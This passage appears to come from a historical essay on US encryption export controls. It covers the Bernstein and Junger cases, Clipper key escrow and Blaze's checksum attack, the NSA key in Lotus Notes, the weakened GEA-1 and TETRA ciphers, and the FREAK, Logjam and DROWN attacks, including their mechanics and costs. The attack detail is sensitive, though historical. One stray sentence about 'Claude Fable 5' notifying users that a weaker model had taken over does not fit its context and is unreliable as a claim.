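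The ruling lasted less than five months. In September 1999 the court's chief judge ordered a rehearing before a larger panel and withdrew the earlier opinion (Hug, 1999, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*). The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and the case went back to Patel that April (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*). Bernstein continued to argue that the new rules were too burdensome. According to his press release, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003), a government lawyer assured the court that officials did not want an email every time researchers at a conference changed an algorithm. Patel dismissed the case in 2003 because nobody was threatening to enforce the rules against Bernstein. No appeals court ever issued a final ruling on whether the rules were constitutional.

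Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, got further with a similar case. He wanted to post encryption programs on his course website, which the rules treated as an export because foreigners could visit the site. The Commerce Department told him in 1997 that four of his five programs were subject to its controls. He could freely export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but might need a licence for the same chapter in electronic form. A district judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that people mostly export encryption code to use it.

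In *Junger v. Daley*, Martin (2000) reversed that decision. He observed that most people cannot read a musical score either, but musicians use scores to communicate, and the First Amendment protects them. Courts may still consider what code can do when deciding how far the government may restrict it, and national security can outweigh free speech. But the government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rules would reduce it. Martin left that question to the lower court, which would have to consider the relaxed rules of 2000. The lower court never ruled on it because Junger settled. In LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*, Junger explains that he did not want to risk the appeals court victory.

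The two professors had therefore won strong support for the idea that source code is speech, but only Junger's appeals ruling remained in force. Neither case established a right to export finished encryption products such as browsers, which most people use without seeing the source code.

### Whether the controls worked

The usual verdict is that the controls failed because software is too easy to copy. The Internet Hall of Fame, for example, writes that the government changed its rules once it was obvious that software could not be contained the way rocket motors could. PGP is good evidence for this. By the mid-1990s, a foreign government, company or criminal could get strong encryption at little or no cost. If the aim was to keep strong encryption from determined people abroad, the controls had failed well before 2000.

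Diffie and Landau judge the export controls by a different aim, which was to keep encryption from becoming widespread. They conclude that the controls succeeded for forty of their fifty years and reduced the use of encryption in the United States as well as abroad. Their conclusion is somewhat more credible because they opposed the controls, and Diffie had helped write the 1996 recommendations for much longer keys. They argue that people rarely buy a product for its security alone, and that encryption works best when developers design it into a system from the start. A rule that kept encryption out of mainstream American products could therefore affect many people who would never look for PGP.

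Diffie and Landau also explain why this mattered to intelligence agencies. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record. If only a few messages are encrypted, encryption itself marks them as interesting, and the agency can store them all. If most are encrypted, even weakly, the agency can no longer sort them quickly and its disks fill up. An agency could therefore tolerate a few PGP users more easily than encryption switched on by default for everyone.

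It is harder to show that the controls caused the delay. Diffie and Landau acknowledge that encryption was hard to build into communication systems and that American customers did not want it enough to pay for a separate domestic version. In a paper drafted in 2000 and revised in 2005, they still described the encrypted share of the world's communications as minuscule. Comparing the United States with other countries does not settle the question, because the controls affected products in the United States and abroad.

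Browser makers had strong ciphers ready and stopped producing weak editions soon after the export limits ended, so the controls probably did hold back encryption on the web. The evidence that they held back encrypted email is weaker. PGP was free, and the export rules did not restrict its use within the United States, yet most Americans never used it. The rules may have discouraged email companies from building encryption in, but they cannot explain why so few people installed PGP.

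## Encryption weakened for particular buyers: Lotus Notes, Clipper, GPRS and TETRA

A 40-bit key weakened a message's protection against thieves as well as against the NSA. In the 1990s the US government and its suppliers also tried designs that would keep thieves out but let the government in. The Clipper chip and Lotus Notes used keys that only the government held. In Europe, ciphers for mobile phones and police radios had much weaker keys than their stated lengths implied, and outsiders could not check this because the designs were confidential.

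### Clipper's escrowed keys

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with 56-bit DES. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that the government worried criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The NSA hurriedly designed an alternative that police could decrypt, and AT&T agreed to use it and recalled the DES model. In return, the government promised to buy the new devices in quantity. A planning document posted online by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 1993) proposed buying 9,000 of them at about $1,000 each.

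In April 1993, the government announced the new chip, Clipper, in the White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993). Manufacturers did not have to use it. Clipper used Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher with 80-bit keys, so trying every key would take about 17 million times as long as with DES. According to the White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994), companies could export products containing the chip to most countries, even though exported encryption was usually limited to 40-bit keys.

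The price of the stronger cipher was key escrow. Each chip had a serial number and its own secret "unit key", and two government agencies each stored half of every unit key. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF). It contained the 32-bit serial number, the call's 80-bit key encrypted with the unit key, and a 16-bit checksum, a short number for checking that the block was genuine. The chip encrypted the whole block with a "family key" that all Clipper chips shared. A wiretap then worked as follows:

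1. The police recorded the encrypted call and its LEAF.
2. They decrypted the LEAF with the family key and read the serial number.
3. They sent the serial number and proof of their legal authority to the two agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a division of the Treasury, which each returned half of the unit key.
4. They combined the halves, used the unit key to decrypt the call's key, and used that to decrypt the call.

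### The 16-bit checksum

The scheme worked only if users could not leave out the LEAF, so a receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had received a valid one. But the chip could check only the checksum, not the serial number or the encrypted key, because it did not have the other chip's unit key.

Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, showed that the 16-bit checksum was too short, because a random 128-bit block has a one in 65,536 chance of passing. A user could test random blocks on their own device until one passed, then send it instead of the real LEAF. The recipient's chip would accept it, and Skipjack would still fully protect the message. Police who decrypted the block would find only random bits where the serial number and key should have been.

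Blaze tried this on a prototype computer card lent by the NSA. Each test took 38 milliseconds, so the average search took 65,536 × 0.038 seconds, or about 42 minutes. That is too long to wait before a telephone call but acceptable for email or stored files, and 60 cards working together would need less than 45 seconds. With a 32-bit checksum, the same search on one card would have taken about five years. Blaze suggested making room for a longer checksum by including only 64 of the key's 80 bits in the LEAF, which would leave the police to find the other 16 by trial. A longer checksum would not have stopped people who wanted to talk only to each other, because they had simpler ways to avoid sending a LEAF.

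NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* replied, correctly, that the flaw did not expose anyone's messages. It added that the designers had known a determined user could disable the police's access, and that such a user would more likely buy a device without escrow. This was a sensible defence of the checksum, but it weakened the case for the policy, because critics had been asking all along why criminals would choose the one product that the police could decrypt.

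### Why key escrow failed

*Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) calls Blaze's discovery the final death blow to Clipper. The chip was already unpopular. Only two of the 320 comments that NIST received in 1993 were favourable, and 80% of Americans opposed the chip in a March 1994 poll.

The government kept trying to introduce key escrow after Clipper, first in software and then with private companies holding the keys. For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin asked 11 people involved in the debate why the government abandoned the policy around 1997. None named Blaze's paper as the decisive reason. Most thought the technology industry had won by arguing that foreigners would not buy products the US government could decrypt. That argument became harder to answer in 1997, when the European Commission rejected key escrow and the Organisation for Economic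 Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 29 mostly rich countries, declined to endorse it.

The interviewees were recalling events from more than 20 years earlier, and several had lobbied for the industry or campaigned for privacy. But Stewart Baker, a former chief lawyer of the NSA, also thought the industry's argument had been very effective, though not necessarily right. He suggested that a company could have stored its Turkish customers' keys in Turkey, under Turkish courts, but said nobody wanted to try.

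The commercial explanation also accounts for the chip's failure better than the technical one. A longer checksum could have repaired much of the flaw, but it would not have given customers a reason to pay over $1,000 for a phone with a built-in government wiretap. Blaze thinks escrow would have failed anyway, partly because Clipper required special hardware when software could encrypt at almost no cost. The database of keys would also have been an attractive target for spies. According to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, the government was the phone's only major customer, and most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for over ten years.

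At first, the police lost less than they had feared. In 2010 they encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretap cases, and it never prevented them from getting the evidence. These figures predate Apple and Google's move to encrypt phones by default in 2014, and they do not cover seized computers or files.

### Lotus Notes and its divided key

Companies and governments used Lotus Notes for email and shared documents. Its developers had the same problem as Netscape, but their customers were large organisations that asked more questions about security. *Crippled Notes export encryption* (1996) quotes Ray Ozzie, who led the program's development, telling a conference that customers had "basically lost confidence in 40-bit cryptography". Lotus, which IBM owned, negotiated a compromise with the NSA and put it into the international edition of Notes 4 in January 1996.

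Charlie Kaufman, one of the developers, posted the company's technical description to a mailing list that month in *Re: Lotus Notes*. For each item it encrypted, Notes chose a random 64-bit key. It then encrypted 24 of those bits with a public key from the US government and attached the result to the data. Only the NSA had the matching private key. The agency could recover the 24 bits immediately and had to search for the other 40, whereas anyone else had to search for all 64:

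2^64 / 2^40 = 2^24 = 16,777,216

An outsider therefore had about 17 million times as much work as the NSA.

| Who is searching | Unknown bits | Average search at a million keys a second | Average search at a trillion keys a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The NSA | 40 | 6.4 days | about half a second |
| Anyone else | 64 | about 292,000 years | about 107 days |

This advantage depended on random padding, which Notes mixed with the 24 bits before encrypting them and sent to the recipient in encrypted form. Without it, an eavesdropper could have taken the government's public key, which was in every exported copy of the program, encrypted all 16.8 million possible 24-bit values, and seen which one matched the attached field. The eavesdropper could then have searched the remaining 40 bits just as the NSA would. The two searches together take 2^24 + 2^40 attempts, barely more than 2^40.

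The recipient's copy of Notes used the padding to rebuild the field and compared the result with the field that had arrived. If the field was missing or wrong, the program would not decrypt the message. Two people would both have had to modify their software to escape the NSA's access. Lotus had copied the idea behind Clipper's LEAF, but its check compared the whole field, which made it much harder to defeat than Clipper's 16-bit checksum.

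The compromise protected customers from the NSA no worse than a 40-bit product would have, and it protected them much better from everyone else. Ozzie still called it a short-term solution in IEEE's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996). A company worried about thieves had good reason to accept it, but it suited a foreign government less well, since such a customer might also want to keep out American intelligence.

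Many Swedish officials learned of the arrangement only in November 1997, when the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* wrote about it (translation passed on by Metzger, 1997, in *RISKS 19.52*). Notes had 400,000 to 500,000 users in Sweden, including all 349 members of parliament, 15,000 employees of the tax agency, and staff at the defence department. The defence department's head of data security said he had not known about the American key. Parliament's director had not known either, and said Sweden should not leave the keys to sensitive information with the US government or anyone else.

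Lotus confirmed the arrangement and said it trusted the authorities to prevent misuse, but it could not say which American agencies had access or what rules they followed. About 60 Swedish companies told a trade association that they did not want keys deposited in the United States, because they feared that a foreign court or a corrupt official would leak their trade secrets. Each message carried part of its own key in a form that the NSA could read; Lotus had not handed over its customers' keys, as the newspaper implied. Anyone who stole the NSA's private key could therefore have read that part of the key for every message from the export edition.

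After the export rules changed in January 2000, Lotus could sell strong encryption almost everywhere. Version 5.0.4 was its first "Global" release, according to madicon's *US export regulation changes* (2000).

### GEA-1 in mobile phones

GEA-1 encrypted mobile data on GPRS, the network standard through which many people first used the internet on their phones in the early 2000s. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) was responsible for the cipher, which had 64-bit keys and a confidential design. Clipper and Notes protected the government's advantage with a secret key, but an eavesdropper could exploit GEA-1 just by knowing how it worked.

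Beierle, Derbez and colleagues (2021) published the first attack on GEA-1 in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2*. The cipher loads its key into three registers, small stores of bits that change at every step, and combines their contents to produce the stream that scrambles the data. Two of the registers hold 64 bits between them, but the way GEA-1 loads the key gives them only 2^40 possible starting states instead of 2^64. An attacker can list the third register's states in advance, which takes 44.5 GiB of memory, and then work through the 2^40 combinations of the other two. The attacker also needs to know 65 bits of the scrambling stream, which can come from a part of the message with predictable contents.

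The researchers concluded that someone had hidden the weakness on purpose, because it arises from a match between the registers and the loading procedure that they considered very unlikely to occur by chance. They found nothing similar in GEA-1's successor, GEA-2, although they broke that cipher too by a less practical method. Amzaleg and Dinur, in *Refined Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Ciphers GEA-1 and GEA-2*, also presume that the designers hid the weakness intentionally. The case rests on mathematics rather than on an explanation from the designers, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if an accidental weakness had reduced GEA-1 to 40 bits, which was also the limit for easy export from the United States.

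GEA-1 lasted much longer than the export limits. A stronger cipher, GEA-3, appeared in the 2000s, but *gea implementation* (2021) reports that most handsets still supported both GEA-1 and GEA-2 in 2021. Ruhr University Bochum (2021), where some of the researchers worked, announced that the team had asked ETSI to remove GEA-2 from phones too, and that ETSI had agreed.

### TETRA's four ciphers

ETSI also produced TETRA, a radio standard that police forces, armies and industrial companies have used for about 25 years. Its four original ciphers, TEA1 to TEA4, all used 80-bit keys, but ETSI intended them for different buyers, as *Encryption made for police and military radios may be easily cracked* describes.

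| Cipher | Intended buyers |
|---|---|
| TEA1 | Commercial users, and police and armed forces in countries that Europe did not consider friendly, such as Iran |
| TEA2 | Police, emergency services and armed forces in Europe |
| TEA3 | Police and emergency services in friendly countries outside Europe |
| TEA4 | Commercial users, though few adopted it |

Midnight Blue, a Dutch security company, extracted the secret ciphers from a radio with funding from a non-profit foundation. In July 2023 it announced that TEA1 shrinks its 80-bit key to 32 bits before encrypting anything, which leaves 4.3 billion keys to try instead of 1.2 × 10^24. Critical Comms' *Five TETRA vulnerabilities found, as full findings released* reports that an ordinary laptop found the key in about a minute. The company had told the Dutch cybersecurity authorities in December 2021 but delayed publication so that users could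 prepare.

An attacker who has the key can transmit as well as listen. Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) explains that TETRA checks a radio when it joins the network but does not authenticate its individual transmissions. This matters for industrial users because their radios often carry commands to machines. In the United States and elsewhere, pipelines, railways and electricity grids relied on TEA1. ETSI had graded its ciphers mainly by how far it trusted the buyer, so American infrastructure had the same weak cipher as the Iranian police.

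ETSI's Brian Murgatroyd defended the design in Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*. He doubted that "backdoor" was the right word, and said that TEA1 could not have been exported with 80 bits of real strength. ETSI also argued that the short key had been adequate when it designed the cipher, which is hard to believe. The workstations Damien Doligez used to break Netscape's 40-bit key in 1995 tried about 800,000 keys a second, and at that rate finding a 32-bit key takes 45 minutes on average. Midnight Blue answered ETSI by breaking TEA1 on a laptop from 1998, in a demonstration shown by Crypto Museum.

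The export rules may explain why TEA1 was weak, but not why the weakness was hidden. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* points out that ETSI could have met the rules by openly giving TEA1 a 32-bit key. The paper also finds parallels to TEA1's shortened key in TEA4 and in TEA7, one of the newer ciphers. ETSI had already revised the standard by the time of the announcement, issuing new specifications and ciphers in October 2022, according to Dark Reading's *TETRA Owner Dismiss Backdoor Claims in Vulnerability Research*.

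The usual advice to users with sensitive traffic was to add end-to-end encryption, which keeps a message encrypted from one radio to the other. In 2025 Midnight Blue reported that this could be weak too, because the product it examined reduced its 128-bit key to 56 bits, the length of a DES key. This finding about one implementation does not show that other end-to-end products have the same flaw.

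### What buyers were told

The government announced Clipper's wiretap feature from the start, and the president's directive promised that it would "not be concealed from the American public". But people who bought AT&T's Clipper phone could still miss it. Shostack (1994), in *Response to NAS Crypto Questions*, looked at two of the phones on display at a hackers' conference and found that the manual did not mention Clipper, although it disclaimed AT&T's responsibility if the government tapped the owner's calls.

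Lotus was also open at first. In a 1999 message, *Re: more re Encryption Technology Limits Eased*, Kaufman complained that people kept discovering the NSA key as though it were a secret, when Lotus had issued a press release about it. He was right about the press release, but it had not reached the people responsible for security in the Swedish government. By then the company's website had become less informative. According to Totten (2007), in *Only NSA can listen, so that's OK*, Lotus told visitors there that the export edition used 64-bit keys and a US-approved system with the uninformative name "Workgroup Differential". Notes did not warn users when it attached the NSA's 24 bits, whereas Claude Fable 5 notified its users when a weaker model had taken over.

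No one announced to buyers of GPRS phones and TETRA radios that the encryption had been weakened. The stated key lengths of 64 and 80 bits were accurate, but the encryption was less secure than they suggested. One of TEA1's developers told Crypto Museum that the reduction was part of the specification and clearly visible in the code, but ETSI kept the specification secret from users such as police forces.

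Some people outside ETSI knew, or at least suspected, that the encryption was weak. In 2006 American diplomats objected to an Italian company's plan to sell TETRA radios to Iran, and a leaked cable about the dispute describes the encryption as "less than 40-bits". A pipeline operator using TEA1 at the time would have had to wait 17 years for Midnight Blue to publish the same information.

Netscape's customers also had weak keys, at 40 bits, but they were better placed than TETRA users because Netscape stated the key length openly. Everyone could see how quickly such keys could be broken, and buyers who needed more protection could look for an additional product such as Fortify. A TETRA user who believed the radio already had 80-bit security had much less reason to look for extra protection.

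## The security failures of 2015 and 2016: FREAK, Logjam and DROWN

Web browsers stopped offering export ciphers after the rules changed in 2000, but many servers still accepted them 15 years later. Between March 2015 and March 2016, researchers published three attacks, FREAK, Logjam and DROWN, that used these ciphers to break connections made by modern browsers.

### How a browser and a server agree on a cipher

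An encrypted web connection starts with a handshake, an exchange of messages that follows the TLS standard. In simplified form, it has four steps:

1. The browser sends a random number and a list of the cipher suites it supports. A cipher suite is a named combination of a method for agreeing on a secret and a cipher for encrypting the data.
2. The server picks a suite from the list. It replies with its choice, a random number of its own, and a certificate containing its long-term public key.
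3. The two sides use the chosen method to agree on a secret, and each derives the connection's keys from it.
4. Each side sends a "Finished" message, which contains a checksum of the whole conversation as that side saw it. Computing the checksum requires the secret.

The first two steps are unencrypted because the two sides do not have a key yet. Anyone who controls the network between them, such as an internet provider or the operator of a wireless hotspot, can therefore change the messages. Cryptographers call this person a man in the middle. In a downgrade attack, the man in the middle makes the two sides use weaker encryption than they both support, for example by deleting the strong suites from the browser's list.

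The Finished messages are supposed to expose such tampering, because the browser and the server will have sent and received different messages and their checksums will not match. But if an attacker can force a key exchange weak enough to break before the handshake ends, they can work out the secret and compute the checksum that each side expects, so the tampering goes undetected.

### Why the export suites were still there

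TLS 1.1, the successor to the 1999 standard, explicitly dropped the export suites. Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017), in *A Messy State of the Union*, explain that software libraries kept the code for them anyway and that some servers still supported them. Email servers were especially permissive because many send a message unencrypted if they cannot agree on a cipher. Their administrators switched on every option, reasoning that weak encryption was better than none.

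Experts knew that export encryption was breakable, but they did not think it mattered until FREAK disproved all their assumptions. The cryptographer Matthew Green gave the usual reasons in *Attack of the week* (2015). Experts assumed that modern browsers did not ask for export suites and that hardly any servers offered them. Even if a connection did use one, an attacker would have to factor a 512-bit number, which seemed too much work to repeat for every connection.

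### FREAK

Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, who tracked FREAK from the University of Michigan, credit its discovery to Karthikeyan Bhargavan of INRIA, a French research institute, and the team behind miTLS, an experimental TLS library. The team announced it on 3 March 2015.

Beurdouche and colleagues had been testing how TLS libraries react to messages in the wrong order. Each cipher suite has its own sequence of messages, and the standard leaves programmers to combine them all in one program. The researchers generated sequences that skipped a message, repeated one, or jumped from one suite's sequence to another's. A correct library should reject all of these.

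In export mode, servers sent a signed, temporary 512-bit key, which an ordinary RSA handshake does not include. OpenSSL and Apple's library accepted such a key in ordinary handshakes anyway, and used it instead of the long key in the certificate to encrypt the connection's secret.

A man in the middle could exploit this by changing the browser's request for ordinary RSA into a request for export RSA. If the server still supported the export suite, it replied with its signed 512-bit key. The attacker passed the key to the browser, presenting the reply as ordinary RSA, and the browser used it. After factoring the key, the attacker could read the secret, forge the Finished messages, and then read or alter everything on the connection.

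Factoring an export key took hours, longer than a browser would wait, so an attacker had to do it in advance. This was possible because servers reused their keys. Generating RSA keys is slow, so by default Apache, a common web server program, made one export key when it started and used it until it restarted. Beurdouche and colleagues say that servers typically ran for days. An attacker could fetch the key, factor it, and then attack any number of connections until the server restarted. Nadia Heninger, a cryptographer at the University of Pennsylvania, factored several such keys on rented Amazon computers, each in about seven and a half hours for $104.

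The team demonstrated the attack on nsa.gov, the website of the agency that had insisted on export-grade keys, and displayed an altered version of the page. *Attack of the week* acknowledges that the NSA had outsourced its website to Akamai, which serves web pages for many customers from its own servers. The demonstration therefore involved Akamai's servers, not the agency's internal systems. The White House website and the FBI's page for reporting tips were also vulnerable.

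Estimates of how many sites were affected depend on which sites the researchers counted. The Cloud Security Alliance published these figures for the day after the announcement:

| Group of sites | Share supporting export RSA |
|---|---|
| Sites with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% |
| All sites found across the internet's IPv4 addresses | 26.3% |
| Alexa's list of the million most popular domains | 9.7% |

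The first group contained about 14 million sites, and most of the vulnerable ones belonged to content delivery networks such as Akamai. These companies run very large numbers of servers with the same settings, which probably explains why the vulnerable share was so much lower among popular domains.

An attack also needed a vulnerable browser. Safari, Internet Explorer, Opera, Android's browser and some versions of Chrome were affected. The Michigan researchers set up a page that tested visitors' browsers, and Adrian reports that 18% of 1.2 million page loads came from vulnerable ones. The figure is rough because people chose to visit the page, some visited repeatedly, and browser makers were already releasing fixes. About 7% of the vulnerable visitors appeared to be using Firefox, whose TLS library did not have the bug. The likely reason was software on the user's computer that intercepts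 encrypted connections to inspect them. The researchers confirmed that Avast's antivirus program caused the problem.

### Logjam

Two months later, a partly overlapping group published Logjam, which attacked Diffie-Hellman key exchange, an alternative to RSA for agreeing on a secret. The server chooses a large prime p and a number g, picks a secret number b, and sends p, g and g^b mod p (the remainder when g^b is divided by p). The browser picks a secret number a and sends g^a mod p. Both sides can now compute g^(ab) mod p, their shared secret.

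With p = 23 and g = 5, for example, a browser that picks 6 sends 8, and a server that picks 15 sends 19. The browser computes 19^6 mod 23, the server computes 8^15 mod 23, and both get 2. An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 8 and 19 but needs one of the secret exponents to compute that result. Finding an exponent from the number it produced, known as the discrete logarithm problem, is trivial for p = 23 and very hard for a large enough prime.

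The export version of Diffie-Hellman limited the prime p to 512 bits. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, an updated version of their 2015 paper, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) show that a man in the middle could force it on a browser that had asked only for the ordinary version. The server signs p, g, its public value and the handshake's two random numbers. But the signature does not cover the name of the cipher suite, and the export message has the same format as the ordinary one, so even a browser that followed the standard could not tell that the server was using an export suite. The browser could protect itself only by refusing short primes, but the major browsers still accepted 512-bit ones.

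The server could choose a new b for each connection, so an attacker could not always break a single key in advance, as was possible with FREAK. But in the best method for computing discrete logarithms, most of the computation depends only on the prime p. This part produces a large table of known logarithms for p, which an attacker can then use to find any exponent comparatively quickly. The researchers spent seven days on this precomputation for each of two primes, using 2,000 to 3,000 processor cores for part of the work. After that, breaking each connection took about 70 seconds. Factoring a single 512-bit RSA key on the computer they used to break the connections would have taken about four days.

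Logjam was a practical attack because so many servers used the same primes. Apache's developers had built one 512-bit prime into the program, and 82% of the vulnerable servers used it. Another 10% used a second prime, and the remaining 8% used 463 different ones. Cryptographers had not considered shared primes dangerous if the primes were long enough. With a short prime, an attacker could do a week's computing once and use the results against every server that shared the prime.

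Seventy seconds was still longer than some browsers would wait, but the researchers found they could keep a Firefox connection open indefinitely, and some command-line programs had no time limit. Some servers also reused b. Microsoft's software kept the same value for two hours, long enough for an attacker to compute it from one connection and use it against later ones.

Adrian and colleagues scanned 539,000 HTTPS (encrypted) sites among Alexa's top million domains. Of these, 8.4% supported export Diffie-Hellman. With tables for only two primes, the researchers could attack connections to more than 7% of the scanned sites. Among all HTTPS servers with browser-trusted certificates, 3.4% were vulnerable.

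### The 1,024-bit primes

The same researchers then asked whether a government could do this to 1,024-bit primes, which most sites using Diffie-Hellman relied on for ordinary, supposedly strong connections. They estimated that the precomputation for one prime would take about six million core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year), compared with fewer than four for a 512-bit prime. Purpose-built chips are much cheaper than general ones for this kind of work, and the researchers estimated that about $13 million of special hardware could process one prime a year, down from hundreds of millions of dollars in their 2015 estimate. They warn that the formula behind these figures can easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

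An agency that did this for a single prime could decrypt connections to 18% of the HTTPS sites in the top million without tampering with any messages. With a table for one other prime, it could do the same to 66% of the virtual private networks (VPNs) that used a common standard, and to 26% of servers for SSH, a system for logging in to computers remotely.

NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe the agency decrypting VPN traffic on a large scale. The process required a recording of both sides of the handshake and any password the two sides had agreed on beforehand, which is what an attacker with a precomputed table would need. The researchers concluded that the documents were consistent with a break of 1,024-bit Diffie-Hellman but did not prove there had been one. The $13 million estimate makes a break more plausible, since the US cryptologic programme that includes the NSA had a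 budget of $10.5 billion in 2012. But the NSA could have used another method, and one document mentions software planted in routers.

### DROWN

DROWN, announced on 1 March 2016, let an attacker use a server that still supported SSLv2 to decrypt recordings of modern TLS connections, as long as the server and the connections used the same RSA key (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, *DROWN*, 2016). SSLv2 was the 1995 version of SSL, and Netscape had replaced it within about a year because it was insecure. Leaving it switched on had seemed harmless because modern browsers no longer used it.

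The attack builds on an idea that Daniel Bleichenbacher published in 1998. Before a browser encrypts a secret with RSA, it adds padding to give the message a fixed format. If an attacker has recorded an encrypted secret and can find out whether a server accepts a message's format, they can send the server thousands of altered versions of the recording and use the responses to work out the original secret. To prevent this, servers substitute a random key when a message is badly formatted and continue, so that an outsider cannot tell the difference.

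In SSLv2 this defence helped the attacker. The server replied with encrypted data immediately, before the client had proved that it knew the key. With an export cipher, only 40 bits of the key were secret, so the attacker could find them by trying every possibility. The attacker then sent the same message again. If its format was correct, the server used the same 40 bits as before. If not, the server generated a new random key, so the attacker could tell whether the format was correct by checking whether the first key still worked.

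To decrypt one connection, an attacker had to record about 1,000 of them, make roughly 40,000 connections to the SSLv2 server, and perform 2^50 trial decryptions, about as much work as trying every 40-bit key a thousand times. The researchers did this in under eight hours on rented Amazon machines for $440. A single decrypted connection can contain a password or the cookie that keeps someone logged in.

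A website could be vulnerable even if it did not support SSLv2, because organisations often used one RSA key for several services. An old email server that supported SSLv2 could therefore expose a carefully maintained website. The researchers found that 17% of all HTTPS servers supported SSLv2 directly, but 33% were vulnerable counting shared keys. Among servers with browser-trusted certificates, the shares were 10% and 22%.

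OpenSSL also had a bug that made a much faster attack possible. It accepted unencrypted key bytes for strong ciphers as well as export ones, which let an attacker find the key one byte at a time. The computation took less than a minute on one PC, fast enough to attack a live connection. *The DROWN Attack* reports that 26% of all HTTPS servers were vulnerable to this version, and that the popular sites open to live attacks shortly before the announcement included yahoo.com, alibaba.com and weather.com.

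### How fast the repairs went

FREAK was simple to fix. Browser makers patched the bug, and server operators switched off the export suites. OpenSSL had already released its patch in January 2015, though without much publicity. The share of vulnerable servers fell by more than four-fifths in a week, probably because a few large content delivery networks ran so many of them.

| Attack | Servers counted | At the announcement | Later |
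|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | HTTPS, browser-trusted certificates | 36.7% | 6.5% after a week, 1.8% after a year |
| DROWN | HTTPS, browser-trusted certificates | 22% | 16% after 25 days |
| DROWN | HTTPS, top million domains | 25% | 15% after 25 days |
| DROWN | All HTTPS | 33% | 28% after 25 days |

Threatpost (2016) reported in August that about 1% of servers still supported export Diffie-Hellman, but did not specify which servers. After Logjam, the main browsers also began to refuse short primes, so users no longer depended entirely on websites for protection. Threatpost also reported that the share of servers vulnerable to DROWN fell from 33% to 16%, but the first figure seems to cover all HTTPS servers and the second only browser-trusted ones, which would make the repair look faster than it was.

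DROWN was harder to repair because browser makers could do nothing about it. Adrian told Threatpost that operators had to track down old software that might be on another server or in another country. Even operators who tried to switch off SSLv2 could fail. OpenSSL's developers had meant to disable it by default in 2010 by removing its ciphers from the standard list, but another bug let servers accept those ciphers from any client that requested them.

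### How much to blame the export rules

Adrian argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the export rules before Netscape's engineers designed SSL 3.0. That is very likely right, because the engineers had no technical reason to add a temporary 512-bit key or to send 88 bits of a 128-bit key unencrypted. But each attack also depended on something else, and the export rules explain some parts of the attacks better than others.

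FREAK needed a programming mistake, as the CERT Coordination Center explained in its security warning, *SSL/TLS implementations accept export-grade RSA keys (FREAK attack)* (Wassermann, 2015). Apple, Microsoft and IBM's libraries had the same weakness as OpenSSL, although a reader of *The FREAK crypto downgrade attack* (Edge, 2015) objected that this was a bug in one library and not a general downgrade attack. When several programming teams make the same mistake, the design probably makes it easy to make. The export suites had added another sequence of messages to an already complicated standard.

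TLS was also complicated for reasons unrelated to the export rules, and its libraries would have had serious bugs without those rules. In the same tests, Beurdouche and colleagues found that Java's library let an attacker impersonate any website by leaving out most of the handshake, a flaw unrelated to export ciphers. But the export rules made the FREAK bug exploitable, because a browser tricked into accepting a 2,048-bit temporary key would still have had a secure connection.

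Logjam is stronger evidence against the export rules, because browsers and servers could follow the standard exactly and still be vulnerable. The designers of SSL share the blame, since a signature that covered the name of the cipher suite would have exposed the attacker's switch to an export suite. The rules did not cause the threat to 1,024-bit primes, which belonged to the strong suites. Those primes became doubtful because computing got cheaper and millions of servers shared them.

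DROWN depended on both the export rules and poor maintenance. SSLv2 would have been badly designed even without the rules, and it replied too early whichever cipher was in use. But the general attack required a search for the secret part of the key, which would have been impossible at 128 bits. The faster attack relied on a bug in code for handling unencrypted key bytes, which only the export ciphers needed. Many operators had also left SSLv2 enabled, although security experts had been telling them to abandon it since the 1990s. In 1996, David Wagner and Bruce Schneier wrote that their own attacks on it would become irrelevant "when servers stop accepting SSL 2.0 connections", but about six million HTTPS servers still accepted such connections twenty years later.

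OpenSSL (2016) reports that its developers had unknowingly fixed the bug behind the faster attack in March 2015, while correcting something else. Almost a year later, more than four million HTTPS servers still lacked the update.

Adrian and colleagues call the leftover export code "technical debt", a programmer's term for complexity that causes trouble until someone removes it. The government was responsible for this code being there, but after 2000 nothing in the rules stopped anyone from removing it. The quick response to FREAK suggests that this was easy for many servers once their operators had a reason to do it. The export rules were therefore the main reason such weak keys existed, but so many servers were still exposed in 2015 mostly because of neglect. The government could still have foreseen some of that neglect, since operators rarely remove a feature that seems harmless.

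Green drew the broader lesson that encryption backdoors always end up hurting the people who demand them. The three attacks only partly support this. As Adrian points out, export-grade encryption was not a backdoor, because anyone with enough computing power could break it. Lotus Notes and Clipper gave the government access through secret keys, and faster computers would not have weakened their security against everyone else in the same way. Both systems had other weaknesses, but FREAK, Logjam and DROWN are not evidence of them.

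### Whether anyone used the attacks

No criminal or government is publicly known to have used any of the three attacks. In August 2016 Adrian thought that probably nobody had, except possibly governments using FREAK. He was not worried about someone attacking his connection in a coffee shop, but he expected the risk to grow over the next five to ten years as computing became cheaper. OpenSSL's developers also thought DROWN was unlikely to be used immediately, because the attack was hard to program.

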